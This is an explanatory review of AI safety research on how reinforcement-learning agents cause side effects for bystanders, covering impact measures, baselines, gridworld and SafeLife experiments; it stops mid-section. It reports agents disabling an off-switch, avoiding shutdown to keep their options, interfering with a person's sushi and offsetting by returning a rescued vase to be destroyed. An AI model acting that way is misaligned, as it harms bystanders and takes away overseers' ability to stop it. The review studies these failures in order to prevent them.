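# Minimising the side effects of AI agents on bystanders and other agents

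## What counts as a side effect on someone else?

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change an agent causes that was not part of its task. For example, a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed reaches its destination on time but soaks the people on the pavement. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives this example and notes that the car may have been tested carefully. It yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, and if its designers asked for the shortest travel time, driving fast through puddles is optimal.

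The pedestrians are bystanders because the car affects them but they have no part in its task. An agent here means any system that chooses actions to achieve a task, whether a simulated learner, a robot or a language model with access to tools. To protect bystanders, researchers have proposed subtracting reward for the changes an agent makes, adding reward when other people do well, or setting limits that the agent must obey however much reward it loses. Designers also plan robots' movements and chores around the people nearby. All these methods depend on a view of what a side effect is and when it is bad.

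### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a high score. At each step, the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the world moves to a new state (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions of the remaining terms.

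Suppose the car is waiting at a stop line, one street from its destination, with the puddle and a pedestrian ahead. It can get there in one step at full speed or in two steps if it drives slowly. It can also take the *no-op*, which means doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The reward is 10 on arrival and 0 at every other step. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

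A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward to expect from a state when the agent follows that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The stop line has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the policy "always drive slowly" and 10 under "always drive at full speed". A *Q-value* is the value of taking a particular first action in a state and then following the policy. Under the best available policy, the Q-values at the stop line are 10 for driving at full speed and 9 for driving slowly. The no-op also has a Q-value of 9, because the car waits one step and then drives at full speed. A trained agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so this car drives through the puddle at full speed.

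A reward function and a value function can also describe the pedestrian's preferences, but nobody has written these functions down. *Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates them from behaviour. For example, if people regularly cross the road to avoid puddles, they probably value staying dry.

Many of the experiments take place in *gridworlds*, simulated worlds made of square cells like a chess board. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of them as minimal safety checks, on the grounds that an algorithm that misbehaves in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Good behaviour in a gridworld is much weaker evidence of how an algorithm will behave elsewhere, because far more can go wrong in a real street or kitchen.

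### Why a good policy does damage

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the explanation of side effects that most later papers start from. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. In the paper's words, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment."

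Indifference to others causes trouble when it is combined with optimisation. In the car example, the reward is the same whether the pedestrian ends up wet or dry, so the car chooses based on speed alone. If $\gamma$ is raised to 0.999, delay barely reduces the value of a drive. The slow drive is then worth 9.99 and the fast one 10, but the car still soaks the pedestrian to gain the extra 0.01.

The best-known gridworld for side effects has the same structure. A box blocks the direct route to a goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this world to test agents, reports a visible reward of 45 for pushing the box straight down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43. A second score, hidden from the agent, also counts the damage and is 35 for the direct route and 43 for the detour.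 An agent that maximises the visible reward therefore traps the box to gain two points.

So far this shows only that the agent has no reason to avoid side effects, not that they are bad. To argue that they are, Amodei and colleagues added the premise that people have arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better. This is plausible for an office or a home, but less convincing where the present arrangement suits some people and not others. It is also a claim about averages, so it doesn't settle whether any particular side effect is bad.

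Side effects can also come from incomplete knowledge, not only from an incomplete reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues stress this cause, citing self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The rule against hitting obstacles was exactly what the users wanted, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward makes a seagull move, which the developers later added. Adding a term for annoyed passengers to the reward would not have helped, because the cars would still have lacked the information they needed to get past the birds.

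### Side effects and externalities

Nobody in the box gridworld wants the box, but pushing it into a corner represents damage that somebody would mind. Most of the simple examples work this way. Amodei and colleagues argued that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding *negative externalities*, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction. If everyone likes a side effect, the agent has no need to avoid it.

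Limiting change is a useful proxy because it requires much less knowledge than the real target, which depends on what all the affected people want. In 2016 the same authors thought practical systems were a long way from a model that rich. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues argue similarly that an agent with no definite information about others can at least try to leave the world close to how it found it.

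Klassen and colleagues count as a side effect any change that results from the agent's plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. Read literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes the broken eggs when the goal is an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues use the same example to argue that a good method should let the agent break eggs, which the task requires, and stop it from breaking a vase that it could have walked around. A method that penalises every change the goal did not mention will also penalise some that the task needs, so it needs another way to allow them, usually a task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty.

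The same side effect can be good for one party and bad for another. Suppose a robot finishes a job and keeps the screwdriver. As Klassen and colleagues observe, that may be good for the robot, which might need the tool again, but bad for anyone else in the house who needs it. Side effects that everyone likes are probably rare when more than a few people are around, so someone has to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Under the externality view, a designer should consider people's interests, but the view doesn't specify how to weigh them.

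### Harming, interfering, misleading and failing to help

An agent can leave a bystander worse off in different ways, and a method that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

Start with *harm*. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it by comparison with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action instead. If $U$ measures how well off the person is, the harm is the average of

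$$\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})$$

over the outcomes that the default action might have produced for that same person. They illustrate it with a disease that kills 50 of every 100 untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 patients and has no effect on the other 40, of whom 20 die. Another cures 80 and kills 20. Both leave 80 survivors, so an agent that looks only at survival rates is indifferent between them. But half of the 20 patients killed by the more aggressive drug would have recovered with no treatment. Its expected harm is 0.1, and the harm of the milder drug is zero.

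The deaths under the milder drug are failures to help, because the disease killed those patients and the doctor did not save them. The comparison counts the other ten patients killed by the aggressive drug as unharmed, because they would have died anyway. A similar problem can arise with bystanders. If one delivery robot blocks a wheelchair ramp that another robot would otherwise have blocked, the wheelchair user is no worse off than if the first robot had stayed away, yet it seems odd to say that the first robot did no harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this counterfactual account with a causal one, on which a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) develops a definition that draws on causation and measures outcomes against a default level of utility. Researchers have not settled on one definition.

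*Interference* means stopping others from making changes they would otherwise have made. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Some penalties for side effects lead it to knock the dish off because they compare the world with the wrong alternative. This preserves the sushi, but the person goes hungry. Interference can be milder. Klassen and colleagues distinguish blocking someone's goal from disrupting their plan. For example, a person who finds the usual corridor closed can still reach the exit, but has to work out a new route.

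An agent can interfere with others without leaving any trace at the end. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift, long after the agent has stopped needing it. If the agent then returned the tool, the shed would look the same as before, even though everyone else who needed the tool had to wait.

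An agent can also *mislead* people without damaging anything they care about. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses its title phrase for unintended changes in what someone knows or believes. If a kitchen robot puts the dishes back in a different cupboard, the next person looks in the old place. If a robot knocks over a "wet floor" sign, someone may walk across the floor and slip. Both people act on a false belief. An agent can also leave people ignorant by moving things to places they don't know about, or do harm by revealing the truth, as when it gives away a surprise party.

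*Failing to help* differs from the other cases because an agent that stands by has usually changed nothing, so a penalty on side effects gives it no reason to step in. A reward that includes other people's welfare does give it a reason. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that their method, which uses such a reward, can encourage an agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them.

Philosophers have long disputed whether that difference matters morally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reviews the main positions. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with a man who plans to do so, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that doing harm needs a stronger justification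 than allowing it, even if two unjustified deaths are equally bad. Cases where inaction looks like doing harm are more awkward for designers of agents. Philippa Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. A robot that has taken on part of a shared job is in much the same position, so its designers cannot assume that its no-op is harmless.

### Users, third parties and the kinds of side effect

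Side effects can also fall on the person who uses the system. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe cars that swerved left and right to locate themselves within a lane, which can startle or panic the driver, especially on a hilly road. Unlike the splashed pedestrian, the driver can complain, give the system feedback, switch it off, or decide that the swerving is worth it to avoid having to steer. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose asking users how much they will tolerate, and using the answer to decide how much efficiency the system should give up to avoid side effects. That seems reasonable for swerving, but the user is the wrong person to ask about splashing, because the pedestrian is the one who gets wet.

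Their classification sorts negative side effects by seven properties.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals (safety-critical) |
| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | paint covers marks on a wall; a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | every road to the destination has puddles (unavoidable) |
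| Frequency | common or rare | a robot pushing a box dirties rugs, in a home full of rugs (common) |
| Stochasticity | deterministic or probabilistic | a robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time (probabilistic) |
| Observability | full, partial or none | a robot can detect the scratch it made, without any information that people mind |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or not | the car splashes people and still arrives (does not prevent it) |

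Several of these affect which remedy can work. If a side effect is unavoidable, an agent that must never cause it can only stop, whereas one that is penalised for it can look for the least bad route. If the agent cannot observe the effect, it depends on somebody else for feedback. Side effects that don't interfere with the task are hard to spot at design time, because testing whether the car arrives will not reveal them. Saisubramanian and colleagues conjecture that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not bad enough to justify withdrawing the product. They offer no count, though they set up a public repository of reported cases.

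None of the seven properties concerns who bears the effect, so a scratch on the owner's wall is classified the same way as a scratch on the neighbour's. This fits the research of the time, which, as Saisubramanian and colleagues remarked, had studied how a single agent's actions affect its environment. With several agents, one might be able to undo another's damage, but feedback on their joint actions would not show whose action caused it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made a related complaint that some leading methods evaluated an agent's actions only by their effect on what that agent could do later.

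## How can an agent measure and penalise its own impact?

An *impact measure* is a number for how much an agent has changed the world. Designers subtract it from the agent's reward, so a change has to earn the agent something before it is worth making. The attraction is that nobody has to list vases, walls and sockets in advance, or find out what every bystander wants. Krakovna and colleagues write the reward at each step as

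$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action leads to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares it with. The *deviation measure* $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. The baseline could be the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and the choice matters a great deal when other agents are also changing the state.

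### Three ways to measure deviation

One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. *Unreachability* is then

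$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. The box gridworld has the same problem. An agent that pushes the box sideways can push it back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't recover the exact starting position. This harmless detour therefore receives the same penalty as trapping the box in a corner.

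*Relative reachability* fixes this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

$S$ is the set of all states, so the formula gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Suppose that in a world with 50 states, one action puts 5 states permanently out of reach and another puts 20 out of reach. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 for both actions if the baseline is among the lost states. Trapping a box in a corner makes every state where the box is elsewhere unreachable, so it gets a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

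Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method is *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. The designer supplies some *auxiliary* reward functions, which are goals the agent is not meant to pursue, and the agent learns the Q-values for each. The penalty for an action $a$ is the change in those Q-values relative to the no-op, written $\varnothing$. In the averaged form that Turner used in later work, the agent's reward is

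$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals and $\lambda$ is the weight. Doing nothing always costs nothing. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal per state, each paying 1 for reaching that state.

The one real difference between the two is that relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve its auxiliary goals. Penalising gains matters when an agent is about to be switched off. After shutdown it can achieve nothing, so avoiding shutdown raises all its Q-values, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder changes people would welcome.

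### A worked example

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, reaching its charging dock and arranging flowers. A vase stands on the shortest route to its destination. If the robot breaks the vase, its Q-value for reaching the dock stays at 0.9, but its Q-value for arranging flowers falls from 0.8 to 0. The mean change is

$$\frac{|0.9 - 0.9| + |0 - 0.8|}{2} = 0.4$$

Taking the shortcut breaks the vase but earns the robot 1 more point of task reward than walking round it. If walking round doesn't change either Q-value, the robot spares the vase only if the penalty for breaking it, $0.4\lambda$, exceeds 1, so the weight $\lambda$ must be above 2.5. At a weight of 2, the penalty is 0.8, and the robot breaks the vase for a net gain of 0.2.

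The threshold depends on things unrelated to how much anyone values the vase. Adding eight auxiliary goals that don't involve vases lowers the mean change to 0.08, so the weight must then exceed 12.5. The 2019 version of AUP sums the changes instead of averaging them, and divides by the sum of the no-op Q-values so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. This gives a penalty of 0.8/1.7, or about 0.47, and a threshold of 2.125. Unrelated goals lower this penalty too, because each one adds to the divisor.

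Walking round the vase can also incur a penalty. If the auxiliary goals are heavily discounted, their Q-values depend mostly on what is nearby, so almost any movement changes them. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors produced a substantial penalty for simply moving.

### Tests in gridworlds, 2018 to 2019

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple Q-learning agent in the box gridworld with each of the three measures, over 10,000 episodes and 20 random seeds. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. They scaled the hidden score so that taking the safe detour scored 1 and trapping the box scored 0. The agent scored 0 with no penalty, and also with the unreachability penalty, whichever baseline they used. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored close to 1.

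However, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who could see that score would have little need for an impact measure. The experiment therefore shows that two of the measures work at some weight and that unreachability fails at every weight they tried, but it doesn't show that a designer could find a good weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its job. This method doesn't require the hidden score, but it doesn't guarantee that the vase is still safe at that weight.

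*Conservative Agency* covers more kinds of trouble, with five gridworlds. In each, the agent earned 1 for its task and a hidden penalty of 2 for a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to be destroyed
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

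Each auxiliary goal assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. By default, there were 30 auxiliary goals and the penalty had a weight of 0.67.

An AUP agent with a perfect model of the world got the best outcome in all five tests. An ordinary Q-learner pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability, in the form Turner and colleagues tested, failed the off-switch and vase tests. They attributed these failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's settings, so the result is weak evidence for using auxiliary goals rather than reachable states. A version of AUP without the world model failed the off-switch test because it compared actions only one step ahead and the shutdown came later.

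In the crate test, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues reasoned that if goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random ones before any resembled "leave the crate alone". They concluded that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. The case for AUP as a protection for bystanders depends on this claim.

In these worlds, the weight $\lambda$ has an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so the scaled penalty for finishing is $\lambda$. The net reward for finishing is therefore $1 - \lambda$, and the agent never finishes if the weight is above 1.

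Gridworlds of this kind have dozens of states. Exact relative reachability requires the distance between every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues accept is impractical in more complex environments. AUP needs only one set of Q-values per auxiliary goal, so it was more likely to work in a larger world.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) builds a larger world from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing live cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or clearing red ones, and then leaves through an exit. The grid also contains green patterns, which don't affect the reward. Many of them are so fragile that one misplaced cell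 destroys them.

The side-effect score measures what happens to the green cells. When an episode ends, the program runs the board forward for 1,000 steps and calculates how far green cells would have to move to make it match a board the agent never touched. An untouched board scores 0 and a board with no green cells left scores 1, but an agent that makes green cells multiply can score above 1. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give an example with seven green cells in which the agent destroys one structure and scores 4/7.

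Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and added a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On unchanging boards, the penalty reduced side effects somewhat, but the agents also completed less of the task. In the building task, a penalty weight of 1 cut the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21 and the share of the task completed from 48% to 42%. A weight of 2 cut them to 0.13 and 27%.

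On boards with *spawners*, which keep producing new yellow cells at random, the same penalty did harm. In the clearing task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to return the board to its starting state. In a third task, where the agent only had to find the exit, even a weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without making it safer.

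Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, which has billions of states. Rewards assigned at random to individual states would have been impractical to learn, so they derived an auxiliary goal from the agent's observations. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the board into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward, then 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this method with plain PPO and with a simple penalty on cells that differed from the start.

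| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher | also few side effects, less reward |
| Clearing red cells | about 75% | about equal | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| Building, with spawners | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

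These are good results for a method that has no information about green cells, but in two of the four tasks the simple penalty prevented more damage than AUP did. The simple penalty counts cells that differ from the start, which is almost the same as the hidden score when nothing on the board moves by itself. It lost that advantage in tasks with spawners. AUP also incurred little penalty for pushing crates, which helps explain why it kept earning reward.

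The higher reward in two tasks is surprising because Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. If so, designers can't count on it to raise reward.

The agents were also tested on the same sets of eight boards they had trained on. In the easiest task, side effects tended to rise with the number of training boards, but AUP's worst setting still beat PPO each time, even with a new board in every episode. With a high enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving altogether.

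Others have since used SafeLife without AUP. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes a separate "virtual safety agent", which learns from SafeLife's side-effect signal and is meant to work on new tasks and boards. Somebody still has to supply that signal, which gives up some of the original ambition. In 2021 Burden and colleagues studied how side effects change as agents improve. They trained agents with PPO and another standard algorithm for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, and tested each agent on 13,000 episodes. Side effects did not always fall as other measures of performance rose, so better training is not a dependable substitute for a penalty. In their review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising for some types of side effect, but found that important problems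 remained unsolved.

### Whose abilities does the penalty protect?

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues criticised methods including relative reachability and AUP for focusing too narrowly on the agent itself. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, if the vase belongs to a neighbour and the robot's auxiliary goals are reaching its dock and folding laundry, breaking the vase changes neither goal's Q-value. The AUP penalty is therefore zero, and increasing its weight won't protect the vase.

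Relative reachability partly accounts for effects on others because it averages over all states, including those where the neighbour's vase is intact, whether or not the robot has any use for them. But this works only when someone can enumerate the states, and it still measures what the robot can bring about. For example, if a robot puts a child's cup on a high shelf, the child can't get a drink, but hardly any state has become harder for the robot to reach because it can easily take the cup down again.

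AUP's defenders can reply that varied auxiliary goals will serve as proxies for other people's goals. Turner and colleagues point out that spilled paint in a factory hinders every objective that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine hinders every product it could have made. If most goals suffer together, an agent that protects a few arbitrary ones will also protect goals that nobody told it about. However, their argument concerns the goal the designers should have specified, which may include not injuring workers, and extending it to whatever a passer-by wants is a further step.

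Some evidence supports the reply. In the gridworld with the pacing person, AUP agents with random goals walked around the person, probably because each random goal assigned a value to every state and removing the person would have made roughly half of those states unreachable. This result is encouraging, but it depends on a complete description of a tiny world and on a harm as drastic as removing the person from it. If an agent only made the person late, all the states that include the person would still be reachable.

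Results from SafeLife, a harder test, count against the reply. If a variety of auxiliary goals protected other interests, adding goals should reduce side effects. Turner and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight goals. One worked well, and four and eight did worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. This surprised them, and they did not establish the cause. Their best guess about the single goal is that destroying patterns lowers the value an agent can attain for almost any goal, so one goal is enough to detect the damage. That may be right, but it doesn't show that a variety of goals protects other interests. SafeLife 1.0 also contains no other agents, so nobody in it wants the green cells, and a low side-effect score can't show that the agent would have respected what somebody else was trying to do. Turner and colleagues add that an agent's auxiliary Q-values may not reflect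 its distant effects at all.

A result in the appendix to the same paper counts against the reply more directly. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, with certainty, and let $k$ be the larger of the two. Then for *every* reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best totals attainable from the two states differ by at most

$$\frac{1 - \gamma^{k}}{1 - \gamma}$$

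The SafeLife experiments used $\gamma = 0.97$. At that value, a change that the agent can make in one step and undo in one step shifts any auxiliary value by at most 1, while the largest possible shift is about 33. Turner and colleagues present this as a merit because it lets the agent move crates and put them back.

This limits how well the choice of auxiliary goals can protect bystanders. A robot that picks up a shared screwdriver can put it down again in one step, so no auxiliary goal of this kind can make the penalty for picking it up large, even if someone else loses a morning's work without it. Standing still with the screwdriver in hand then adds no penalty, because the no-op has the same result. A designer could increase the penalty's weight, but that would also penalise every other change more, and the agent may stop working before the weight is high enough to keep it from taking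 the screwdriver. Varied goals can plausibly protect bystanders from lasting damage to things the goals happen to cover. They offer much less protection against losing the use of something for a while, or against changes that are easy for the agent to undo but hard for anyone else.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the Q-values, which measure the agent's abilities, with scores from any evaluator, such as a small language model. The paper lists three limits of the original penalty: it needs optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose the weight, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. To address the last two, the new method adjusts the weight during use to hit a target rate of violations.

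They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, including deception and stealing. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated how useful each available action was in the game. Five copies of a weaker model each scored the same actions on a different concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games lack a no-op action, so the method compared each action with whichever had the fewest violations. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5% and a reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the reward 55.5. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward 39.5, not far above the 35.0 earned by always taking the least harmful action. A language model also counted the violations, so these rates are only as good as its judgement.

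In this version, a bystander's loss can count even if the agent has no use for what was lost, because an evaluator asked about harm can score it directly. But impact measures were originally attractive because they could work without information about what anyone cares about, as AUP did in SafeLife. These evaluators start from a list of five things people care about, and their penalty covers a loss only if one of the evaluators detects it.

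## What should effects be compared with when others are acting too?

An impact measure compares the world with a baseline. Choosing the baseline is easy in the box gridworld, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state and the state after the agent does nothing are the same. In a kitchen or a street, other people are changing things too, and an agent that is penalised for what they do has a reason to stop them.

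Suppose a robot starts cleaning a kitchen with a sandwich and a cup on the counter and the window open. At step 4 someone eats the sandwich, at step 6 the robot closes the window, and at step 10 the robot breaks the cup. Researchers have mainly considered three baselines, and they give different answers about what the robot has changed by step 10:

- The *starting state* is the kitchen at step 0. Compared with it, the sandwich, the window and the cup have all changed.
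- The *inaction* baseline is the kitchen at step 10 if the robot had taken the no-op at every step. The sandwich is gone there too, so only the window and the cup count.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the kitchen if the robot had acted as it did up to step 9 and taken the no-op only at step 10. The window is already closed there, so only the cup counts. The robot paid for the window once, at step 6.

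Krakovna and colleagues write these baselines as $s_0$, $s_t^{(0)}$ and $s_t^{(t-1)}$, where the number in brackets is the time from which the agent does nothing.

### Interference and offsetting on the conveyor belt

In the sushi gridworld, once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state where the dish exists. If the baseline is the starting state, relative reachability penalises the agent for this loss, although the person caused it. The agent can avoid the penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person eats it.

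The trained agents did this. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With relative reachability or attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, the score fell to 0, so adding the penalty made the agent worse for the person. With either inaction baseline, the score was close to 1. The agent with the simple unreachability penalty also left the sushi alone, but only because it can't recover the exact starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect its choices.

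A second conveyor-belt world shows a fault in the inaction baseline. The belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. A robot rewarded for lifting someone's phone off a railway track would have the same reason to put it back.

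Whether offsetting occurs also depends on the deviation measure. Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses does not penalise taking the vase off the belt, because the agent can always put it back, so there is nothing to offset. The discounted version scored 0, as did every measure that also penalised gains. All the penalties worked well when the baseline was the starting state or stepwise inaction.

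### Effects that arrive late

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting because the agent is penalised for each change only once, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, doing nothing for the last step would not have saved it, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. The agent compares a rollout from its actual state with one from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value $V_x$, such as the reachability of a state $x$, with a weighted average over the rollout:

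$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps after the agent drops it. A goal that needs the vase has a value of 1 until the vase breaks and 0 from then on. The discounted average after dropping the vase is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, compared with 1 if the agent holds on to it. The agent is therefore penalised for a loss of 0.81 as soon as it lets go.

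Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent that has to open a front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase. Closing the door would not cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

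*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes a worse case. (Vika is Krakovna's name on the forum LessWrong.) An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination. If it then does nothing, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so braking would probably add a penalty.

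Closing the door and braking are also offsetting, because they undo what the agent did earlier. But an intact vase was the purpose of the conveyor-belt task, while an open door was only a means of getting to the store. None of the three baselines accounts for this difference.

| Baseline | Interferes with other people? | Undoes the task's result? | Ignores late effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes, with relative reachability or attainable utility | no | no |
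| Inaction | no | yes, with most deviation measures | no |
| Stepwise inaction | no | no | yes without rollouts, and sometimes with them |

The two middle columns come from the conveyor-belt experiments, and the last column comes from reasoning about examples like the door. As in the box gridworld, a score of 0 means the penalty failed at every weight Krakovna and colleagues tried.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalise the agent repeatedly for one action and never penalises it for doing nothing. Both are real advantages, but they also apply to the car in the red-light example.

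### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do another task afterwards in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase, it can't later put flowers in it. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for how easily it could complete an unknown later task:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_T)}\big]$$

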